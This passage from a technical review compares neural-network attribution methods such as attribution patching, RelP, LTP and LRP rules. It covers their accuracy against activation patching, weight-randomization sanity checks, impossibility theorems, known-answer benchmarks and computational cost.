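Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by treating the rest of the network as linear:

(n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n.

The first factor is the change in the component's activations, and the second is the derivative of L with respect to those activations at the original prompt. If the component outputs a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying each change by the matching derivative and adding up the products. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the derivatives for every component.

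The estimate can be wrong when a later layer is nonlinear. Suppose a component with an activation of 2 feeds a unit that computes max(0, a − 1), and the patch prompt gives the component an activation of 0. Patching lowers the unit's output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. The derivative at 2 is 1 and the activation changes by −2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of −2.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two methods on the connections between components. The estimates accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways attribution patching can miss an important component. An attention softmax may be so saturated that its slope is close to zero, even though a larger change would affect the output. Large positive and negative effects may also nearly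 cancel, so the estimate depends on small errors in each.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the network's response after the patched component, as in the ReLU example, rather than to the component's own activation function. They reduced the error by adding ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is the change in activation and H contains the second derivatives of L. This takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82 percent. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead corrects the estimates with a small number of real patching results. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error.

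### Replacing the gradient with relevance coefficients

RelP keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the derivative with a propagation coefficient ρ:

(n(x′) − n(x)) · ρₙ.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) multiplies an activation by the coefficient to get the activation's score. RelP therefore also needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

In a ReLU network without normalisation, the basic rule of LRP gives the ordinary derivative, so RelP and attribution patching would be identical. The two methods differ in transformers because RelP uses special rules for other operations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treated the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant, used the ratio of activation to pre-activation for activation functions, and halved the scores at gates. They used no special rule for attention. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, so only the first two rules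 distinguish RelP from attribution patching in those models.

Root-mean-square normalisation shows what the constant divisor changes. For the activations (1, 7), the layer divides by 5 and its second output is 1.4. Two possible patches change that output as follows:

| Activations from the patch prompt | Actual change | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | −1.2 | −0.19 | −1.2 |
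| (1, 1) | −0.4 | −0.02 | −1.2 |

RelP is exact for the first patch because the divisor stays at 5. The second patch reduces the divisor from 5 to 1, and RelP's error is larger than attribution patching's. Swapping two names in a sentence probably leaves the overall size of most activations about the same, which favours RelP.

### Finding the indirect object

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Anna and Tom, using three sentence templates. For eight language models, they computed the correlation between the measured effects and each method's estimates. They did this separately for the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of feed-forward layers (MLPs), and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A correlation of 1 means the estimates are exactly proportional to the measured effects.

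| Model | MLP, attribution patching | MLP, RelP | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
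| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Part of this gain may come from the first MLP layer, where plots for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large show a clear improvement. A few badly estimated large effects can pull a correlation close to zero.

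For attention outputs, RelP's advantage over attribution patching was small in most models because attribution patching already worked well there, leaving little room for improvement. Attribution patching did slightly better in GPT-2 Small, and RelP led by at most 0.032 in five of the other seven models. RelP's lead was larger in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B.

RelP improved the residual-stream estimates in every model, but the estimates were less accurate for larger models in all three families tested at more than one size. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, the correlation was only 0.549, so the estimates accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in the measured effects. It is therefore uncertain how well RelP would work in models larger than these.

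Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. Doubling every estimate leaves it unchanged, so a high correlation shows that RelP estimates the relative sizes of the effects well, but it doesn't show that RelP correctly predicts how much the logits change.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Many researchers use patching to find a circuit, a small set of components responsible for a behaviour. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients for finding circuits in the language model Pythia-70M. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The components were features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

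They used 300 examples to score the features and 100 others to test the resulting circuits. In the test, they kept the circuit and replaced everything outside it with average activations. The faithfulness score was

(L(circuit) − L(nothing kept)) / (L(full model) − L(nothing kept)),

so a score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full model's preference for the correct verb. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest, which should give a score near 0.

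RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed 10 steps along its path. RelP did better when the components were individual units, and when the researchers removed the nodes that represent the autoencoders' errors in attention and MLP layers. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual units to account for half. The evaluation left out the first third of each circuit because early layers often respond to particular words, which may not recur in the test examples.

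Replacing everything outside the circuit at once tests the components together, so this experiment complements the correlations with single-component patching. But it covers only one small model and three sentence structures. It shows similar accuracy with less computation.

### Why this does not validate input scores

Both experiments used short templated prompts with a known alternative and a one-token answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave longer generated texts and cases without a suitable patch prompt to future work. The results also concern internal components and, for two reasons, do not carry over directly to scores for input features.

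The two prompts about Anna and Tom differ only in the names, so the token "book" has the same embedding, or initial list of numbers, in both. Patching that embedding has no effect, and RelP multiplies the embedding's coefficient by a difference of zero. Patching and RelP therefore agree on "book" even if its coefficient is badly wrong. An ordinary LRP explanation multiplies the coefficient by the embedding itself, so any error would appear in the score.

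A coefficient can also be accurate for one replacement and inaccurate for another. In the ReLU example, the component's activation is 2 and its coefficient is 1. The coefficient correctly predicts that lowering the activation to 1.5 reduces the output by 0.5. But it predicts that lowering the activation to zero reduces the output by 2, when the actual reduction is 1. Agreement on name swaps therefore does not show that the same coefficients measure the effect of setting components to zero.

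Activation patching also has limits as a standard. In the saturated network that motivated DeepLIFT, setting either feature alone to zero doesn't change the output, so a method that agreed perfectly with patching would score both features zero. Patching correctly measures the effect of changing one part, but these effects need not add up to the output or show how the parts work together.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

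*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTP, a method that scores both inputs and internal components without a patch prompt. A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying the final activations by a list of weights stored for that token. LTP carries this list backward through a linearised version of the model. At each component, it multiplies the resulting list by the component's activations and adds up the products to get a score. LTP needs only one forward and one backward pass to score every component.

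LTP treats softmax as AttnLRP does and uses adjustable weights to divide scores between the paths into a layer. By default, attention values get half the score and queries and keys get a quarter each, while a gate and the activation it multiplies get equal shares. AttnLRP's equal splits give the same proportions, so the two methods should produce similar scores. However, the main comparisons include neither AttnLRP nor RelP.

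The most direct evidence comes from a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 200 indirect-object prompts. Jantsch and colleagues patched all 1,024 attention heads and found that the effects of patching had a correlation of 0.80 with the LTP scores. Fourteen heads were in the top 20 by both measures. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.39, but about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was largely noise. Among the remaining heads, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs of the scores and effects always matched.

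Jantsch and colleagues also ranked attention heads and MLP units together, then removed or restored them in order of importance. Their faithfulness score combines how quickly the correct token's probability falls and recovers:

| Ranking method | Factual statements | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| Size of attention-head activations | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 |

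On indirect objects, LTP scored lower than a ranking by the size of attention-head activations, which does not depend on which token is being explained. Jantsch and colleagues point out that LTP's first few components raised the correct token's probability above 140 percent of its original value. The probability then fell as components that suppressed the token returned, which lowered the overall score. LTP also explains only the chosen token's logit, so it can miss a component that helps by lowering the logits of competing tokens.

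For input tokens, LTP had the best score on all three datasets, although average attention weights came close on questions about short texts, scoring 72.4 to LTP's 74.8. LTP took 129 seconds to attribute these longer prompts, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

The best weights differed between inputs and components. On factual statements, input scores were most faithful when 50 to 70 percent of the weight went to the paths that carry content, such as attention values. Component scores were best when those paths got about 20 percent and most of the weight went to gates, queries and keys. Rules chosen because they predict the effects of internal components may therefore explain inputs poorly.

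### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP to find individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward layers, that matter for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, they also treated the attention weights as constants. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated that preference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result and used ten backward passes instead of one.

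They then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tested. These interventions confirm that the neurons affect the answer, but the circuit looks tidier than the full set of 257 because people selected which neurons to include.

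In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether such circuits are specific to a particular task. They used RelP and a form of integrated gradients on six tasks and five models, with 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they selected the highest-scoring 10 percent of components, then defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples.

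RelP's neuron circuits were generally specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The exception was the indirect-object task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The shared neurons made up a median of only 4.5 percent of the circuit for any one example, so they describe little of what the model does in a particular case. When the components were whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, the median rose to 78.4 percent, but the difference in accuracy loss shrank to 5.4 points.

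RelP and integrated gradients also found different circuits. Of the heads and feed-forward layers that either method selected for a task, both selected only 23 percent. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56 percent. Both methods are meant to approximate patching, so their disagreement suggests that at least one of them often approximates it poorly on these tasks.

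A search for language-specific neurons had mixed results. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP to score neurons in LLaMA2-7B on English, Chinese and Vietnamese texts. For each language, they selected neurons whose score distributions had unusually high peaks or extreme values, then set their outputs to zero. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37.2 to 22.3 percent. It also lowered accuracy on an English test from 45.8 to 35.2 percent, almost as much as removing the English set, which lowered it to 34.8. Removing the Chinese set lowered accuracy on a Chinese test by only 1.6 points, while removing an equal number of random neurons lowered it by 3.1. This contradicts Le and Li's claim that their method consistently beats random selection.

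Comparisons on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a collection of circuit-finding tasks, are also less favourable to RelP than the indirect-object correlations. Arora, Wu and colleagues used RelP to score connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1. Its special rules gave no overall advantage over the ordinary gradient used in attribution patching. Error averaged 0.08 for both methods, compared with 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for a random ranking.

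*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) trains the scores instead of deriving them from propagation rules. At each training step, the method chooses a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others with activations from a second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. This accounts for how components work together, unlike patching them one at a time. The method outperformed every baseline tested on the benchmark, including AttnLRP and activation patching. AttnLRP still ranked components much as activation patching and the trained scores did. The weaker gradient methods differed from these three mainly on feed-forward layers, where RelP also had some of its largest gains over attribution patching.

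## Tests of what the scores say about the network

Pixel removal, Sensitivity-n and activation patching compare scores with the network's response to a changed input or activation. Another test is to change the network itself and check whether the scores change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained weights with random ones. The weights hold everything a network learned in training, so scores that stay the same after this replacement cannot describe what it learned.

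### Replacing the trained weights

The main version of the test starts at the output layer and has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. They tested Inception v3 on photographs, and smaller networks on images of clothing and handwritten digits.

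Gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM both passed, because their heatmaps changed when layers were randomized. Grad-CAM scores image regions by the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, because its heatmaps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the scores from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, also failed.

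With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after stayed high. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the pixel values. A pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so a digit on a blank background keeps its shape. The same applies to the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and to Re3, which equal gradient × input in ReLU networks. For all of these methods, much of the information about the network is in the signs of the scores.

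In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Gradients again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produces pictures similar to some of these heatmaps. A person who judges a heatmap by whether it outlines the object could therefore accept one that contains no information about the network.

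### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or DeepLIFT, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) did in *When Explanations Lie*, using 200 images for each of three networks. DeepLIFT passed, while the positive-only rule and the alpha-beta rule with its usual settings failed. Guided backpropagation failed again, although Sixt and colleagues found that a bug in the earlier code had kept its heatmaps identical even when early layers were random.

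The small network shows how a rule can ignore the output layer. Its output weights are 2, −1 and 1, and for the input (2, 1) the positive-only rule gives 4.8 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Replacing the output weights with random values of 0.5, −3 and 2 changes the output from 6 to −4 and the basic rule's scores from (6, −3) to (−4, −3.5). The positive-only rule now gives −3.2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. After scaling, this is the original heatmap with the sign reversed, because the rule still sends the entire output through unit 1.

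In deeper networks, the effect does not depend on which output weights happen to be positive. The positive-only rule passes scores down a layer by multiplying them by a matrix without negative entries. Each column contains the fractions that one unit passes to the units below. Consider a network without biases that uses the same matrix in every layer:

Z = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.7].

The first unit passes 80 percent of its score to the first unit below and 20 percent to the second, while the second unit passes on 30 and 70 percent. If the score for class A starts at the first unit and the score for class B at the second, the two features receive these shares:

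| Layers | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.599, 0.401 |

Every layer replaces the columns of the matrix product with weighted averages of the previous columns, so the columns become more alike. When they are multiples of one another, the matrix has rank one, and any starting scores produce the same heatmap up to scale and sign. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In convolutional layers whose filters cover a single position, the columns converge separately at each position. Overlapping filters spread this convergence across the image more slowly.

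Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If the columns of the matrix were (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the shares would still add up to 1, but after five layers they would be (16.5, −15.5) for class A and (−15.5, 16.5) for class B. The classes remain distinct, but the scores become very large. This fits the experiments, in which the alpha-beta rule stopped converging only for large values of α and β, and then produced noisy heatmaps.

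Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence by starting from two random sets of scores in an upper layer, propagating both down, and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they differ only in scale. Nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99, and the positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999 in a network with just six layers. The basic rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative scores influence each other at every layer. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

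They also computed heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class on the same image. For the converging methods, the SSIM between the two heatmaps was very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In one example on VGG-16, the positive-only heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled from 0 to 1, differed by a total of only 0.0004.

Using the basic rule in the top layers makes VGG-16's heatmaps depend on the class again, but doesn't prevent the convergence in ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers feed into an average over all positions. Contrastive LRP, which subtracts a heatmap for the other classes, increases class sensitivity but doesn't change the convergence in the lower layers. Sixt and colleagues accept that this may not matter for some tasks. For example, signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan may be local features that don't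 require comparing competing objects.

### Objections to the weight test

Several replies concern how the test compares heatmaps. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that integrated gradients passes when the comparison uses signed scores rather than absolute ones. The result also depends on the training task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced different heatmaps for a random network, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

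Binder, Weber and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop LRP, make a more fundamental objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Using 1,000 photographs and three networks, they compared the weight test with one that replaces the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were clearly better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients at identifying regions that affected the output, but did worse on the weight test.

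A method that returned new random noise for every image would get an almost perfect result on the weight test while explaining nothing, because SSIM depends on how two heatmaps vary together. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves part of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on the grass, whatever the upper weights are. A faithful explanation should therefore give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer can leave the output similar. Binder and colleagues found a strong correlation between the logits of ResNet-34 before and after randomising a single layer, so the heatmaps should have been similar too.

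Large activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are randomised. Suppose activations of 10 and 1 feed into the same unit through random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the larger activation makes a positive contribution, the smaller one contributes more only about 3 percent of the time. A region with strong activations will therefore often influence a randomised network's output too.

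Binder and colleagues still agree that randomising the weights should change an explanation. They recommend using the test only to detect whether the explanation changes, and advise against ranking methods by how much it changes. This limit is sensible, but it does not resolve the problem with the positive-only rule, which gave almost identical heatmaps for two classes when Sixt and colleagues compared them. The network and the image stayed the same in that comparison, so partly preserved weights cannot explain the similarity. Noise may account for some of the change in gradient heatmaps, but not for this similarity.

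*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers an explanation for both sets of results. A ReLU unit without a bias switches on only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the input. Rules that discard negative signals add up the weights of such units without subtracting any. The parts that point in other directions tend to cancel, leaving something close to the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a random network with one hidden layer and sufficiently many units. The resulting heatmaps look sensible and identify information the network uses, so removing high-scoring pixels changes the output, but they don't reliably show which class that information supports.

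### Different networks for the same function

Randomizing a network's weights changes the function it computes. Some other changes to the weights leave the function the same, and a method with implementation invariance gives the same scores before and after them.

Take the function x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 1). A network that adds the features directly gets contributions of 1 and 1 under the positive-only rule. For non-negative inputs, the same function can also be written as

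ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁).

For the input (1, 1), the two hidden units output 3 and 1, and the network outputs 2. The positive-only rule assigns all of this output to the first unit, then splits it 2 to 1 between x₁ and x₂, giving contributions of 1.33 and 0.67. The gamma rule with γ = 1 gives 1.2 and 0.8, while gradient × input and the basic rule give 1 and 1 for both networks. Since x₁ and x₂ have the same effect on the output, the uneven scores come from the propagation rule.

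How a method treats biases can have the same consequence. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 is another way to compute x₁ + x₂. If NNexplainer keeps the biases separate, the contributions for (1, 1) are still 1 and 1. If it spreads them, the first hidden unit's weighted value of 1 becomes 2, and the output bias then scales the scores of 2 and 1 by 2/3, giving contributions of 1.33 and 0.67. Spreading the biases therefore restores completeness but breaks implementation invariance.

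A related problem arises when two features always have the same value. On such data, 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ give identical predictions, but for the input (1, 1), gradient × input assigns scores of (2, 0) for the first function and (1, 1) for the second. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) criticizes DeepLIFT for not generally treating redundant features alike, because its multipliers depend on the weights and paths from each feature. Unequal treatment is less clearly a flaw, since the two functions respond differently when only one feature changes, and a reader who wants to know which feature the network uses needs the unequal scores.

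### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's positive contribution can be no better than a guess as evidence that increasing the feature would increase the output, though people often interpret it that way. This result applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions sum to the difference between the output and a reference output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

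The theorem also assumes that the reference includes feature values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which an all-zero reference usually does. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Two models with one feature show why the inference fails. Model A computes ReLU(x), and model B computes 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5). Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness with a reference of zero forces a contribution of 1 in both cases. But near x = 1 the output of A rises with x and the output of B falls. The propagation rules give these scores:

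| Quantity at x = 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, reference 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NNexplainer, biases spread | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule (same as gradient × input and Re3) | 1 | −2 |
| Change in output when x rises to 1.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart. Suppose a user looks at the contribution and decides whether the output is rising or falling. Let the specificity be the probability of recognising a rising model in the worst case, and the sensitivity the same for a falling one. The theorem states that

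specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who recognises every falling model at least 90 percent of the time will recognise some rising models at most 10 percent of the time. The user would do just as well by ignoring the contribution and guessing "falling" 90 percent of the time.

DeepLIFT is complete with respect to its reference, and DeepSHAP with respect to the average over its references. Neither fits the theorem's framework exactly, since their scores can depend on how a network computes its function, but both fail on the pair above. The basic rule, Re3 and front-propagation are not complete in this sense when a ReLU network has biases, because the constant they leave over changes from one linear region to the next. Without biases, their contributions add up to the difference from an all-zero reference. But the output of a network without biases is proportional to the distance along any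 line from zero, so such networks cannot compute model B and do not satisfy the assumption about rich models. AttnLRP is not complete either, because biases and softmax absorb part of the score.

A method can be unreliable even if the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients correctly show how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature. Gradient × input has the same sign as the slope only when the feature is positive, so the reader has to reverse the sign for a negative feature. None of these methods can describe the effect of a change that moves the input into another linear region.

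Trained networks might behave better than a worst-case theorem implies, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples. They varied one feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They then tested how well the feature's contribution predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. The experiments did not include LRP or DeepLIFT.

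The result concerns predicting the effect of changing a feature, so it does not contradict the use of contributions to divide up the output's difference from a reference. In model B, the rise from 0 to 1 does increase the output by 1. Sarpong and Commey regard many reported failures of attribution methods as cases where someone used a method to answer a question it was not designed for, and this is an example.

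In a different impossibility result, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when a group of features is correlated, one score per feature cannot represent even some very simple functions, whereas scores for groups of features can. This suggests that more elaborate propagation rules would not remove the whole problem, because part of it comes from giving each feature a separate score.

### Querying the model directly

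A user who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model. For a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying random values within the range of interest and reporting an effect if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount. This never reports an effect for a feature that has none. If changing the feature by some amount changes the output by at most L times that amount, the probability of detecting a real effect after n trials is at least

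1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest effect of interest and δ is the largest change to the feature. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the effect with a probability of 92 percent.

The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90 percent requires about 20,000 runs. Contributions can indicate which features to test first, as LRP did with the source tag in the horse photographs.

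### Benchmarks with known answers

Tests on trained networks have no correct scores to compare with, since nobody knows exactly how such a network uses its inputs. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function:

| Test | What the network does | What good scores should do |
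|---|---|---|
| Conflicting features | One feature cancels the effect of another | Reveal the conflict |
| Pertinent negatives | The output depends on a feature being zero | Give that feature a nonzero score |
| Shattered gradients | The slope jumps, as in ReLU(x − 100) | Stay stable under tiny input changes |
| Feature interaction | One feature determines another's weight | Reflect the weight in use |
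| Uncertainty | Some features raise every logit equally | Give those features low scores |

The propagation formulas imply that these methods can fail on pertinent negatives. If a network outputs 1 − x, then at x = 0 both gradient × input and DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 give the feature a score of 0. DeepLIFT with a reference of 1 gives it a score of 1.

The benchmark also includes logical functions, images with irrelevant backgrounds and texts with an inserted trigger. Running it on common methods revealed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library that a comparison on ordinary data could easily have missed. However, knowing how a network works is not always enough to determine the correct scores, as the single unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) showed. When features interact, a benchmark therefore partly tests whether a method follows the same scoring convention as the benchmark's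 designers.

Recent comparisons on trained networks rely on weaker standards. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The gradient scored 0.556, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule 0.727, the epsilon rule 0.775 and a combination of rules built around the gamma rule 0.842. This supports using the gamma rule to find objects in images. But an explanation would lose points for correctly showing that the network relied on a source tag in the corner, and one that outlined the object regardless of the class could score well.

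*Feature salience* (2026) varies whether a feature is useful in the training data. It trains image classifiers on three kinds of data, in which a watermark is associated with one class, equally common in both classes, or absent. It then compares the heatmaps of five methods, including the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, on test images with and without the watermark, and runs a similar experiment with the lightness of the images. The paper concludes that a feature's visual prominence affects the explanations more than its usefulness for the task does. This is consistent with the resemblance between heatmaps and edge detectors, but a watermark that is useless for the task can still affect a trained network's output. Adding and removing the watermark while recording the logits would show whether the network responds to it or the heatmap is misleading.

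## What each method costs and what it needs besides the network

Speed is one of the main arguments for propagation over sampling methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP. Oh calls NNexplainer simple and fast because it needs only a feedforward calculation, and Viaña suggests running front-propagation in real time alongside a deployed model. The computation a method needs depends on whether it starts from the input or the output.

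### The order of multiplication

For a network with three hidden layers, the contributions are the matrix product

C = W₄ · D₃ · W₃ · D₂ · W₂ · D₁ · W₁ · diag(x).

Each W holds the weights of one layer, with one row per unit. Each D is a diagonal matrix of transformation rates for NNexplainer, slopes for front-propagation, or ratios of activation to pre-activation for the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Which neighbouring pair is multiplied first affects the amount of arithmetic but not the product. NNexplainer and front-propagation multiply from right to left, so every intermediate result has one column per input feature, whereas LRP multiplies from left to right, so every intermediate result has one row per output to be explained.

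Multiplying a p × q matrix by a q × r matrix takes p·q·r multiplications. A network with 13 inputs, as many as the Boston housing data have, three hidden layers of 64 units and one output therefore needs these multiplications:

| Layer | Forward pass | Contributions, forward | Contributions, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 inputs to 64 units | 832 | 832 | 832 |
| 64 units to 64 units | 4,096 | 53,248 | 4,096 |
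| 64 units to 64 units | 4,096 | 53,248 | 4,096 |
| 64 units to 1 output | 64 | 832 | 64 |
| Total | 9,088 | 108,160 | 9,088 |

Propagating contributions forward takes about as much computation as 12 forward passes, and propagating them backward takes about as much as one. Both need an ordinary forward pass first to find the activations. Scaling by the D matrices adds about 2 percent in either direction. The forward total assumes that the program skips the zeros in diag(x). Oh's algorithm instead uses a general matrix multiplication, which brings the forward total to 118,144, or exactly 13 passes.

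Going forward takes fewer multiplications than going backward when a network has few inputs and many outputs. With 2 inputs, the same hidden layers and 100 outputs, a forward pass takes 14,720 multiplications. Explaining all 100 outputs takes 29,312 multiplications going forward, equivalent to about 2 forward passes, and 838,400 going backward, equivalent to about 57. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the general rule for derivatives, which is to go forward when a function has at least as many outputs as inputs and backward when it has fewer.

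### Checking the published claims

Oh gives the computational complexity of an explanation as O(N²(M − 1)) for a network with M layers of N units each. Such a network has M − 1 weight matrices with N² weights each, so this is the complexity of a single forward pass. But NNexplainer multiplies each weight matrix by a matrix with one column per feature, which takes N³(M − 1) multiplications because this network has N features. For five layers of 64 units, that is 1,048,576 multiplications, compared with 16,384 from Oh's formula.

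Oh also describes the time for an explanation as proportional to the time for a prediction. This is correct while the number of features stays the same, because both times then grow together as the network gets larger. But doubling the number of features roughly doubles the ratio of explanation time to prediction time, so the description doesn't hold across datasets with different numbers of features.

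Viaña gives the computational complexity of front-propagation as O(Σ Nₕ), where Nₕ is the number of units in hidden layer h, and equates this with the complexity of one inference. The formula counts units, but the amount of computation in a forward pass depends on the connections between them. The example network has 192 hidden units but needs 9,088 multiplications. The formula also omits the number of inputs. By Viaña's definition, the matrix for each layer has Nₕ rows and one column per input, so the matrices for this network contain 2,496 coefficients. Viaña also claims that front-propagation and back-propagation have the same time complexity, but this holds only if the number of inputs is fixed or similar to the number of outputs.

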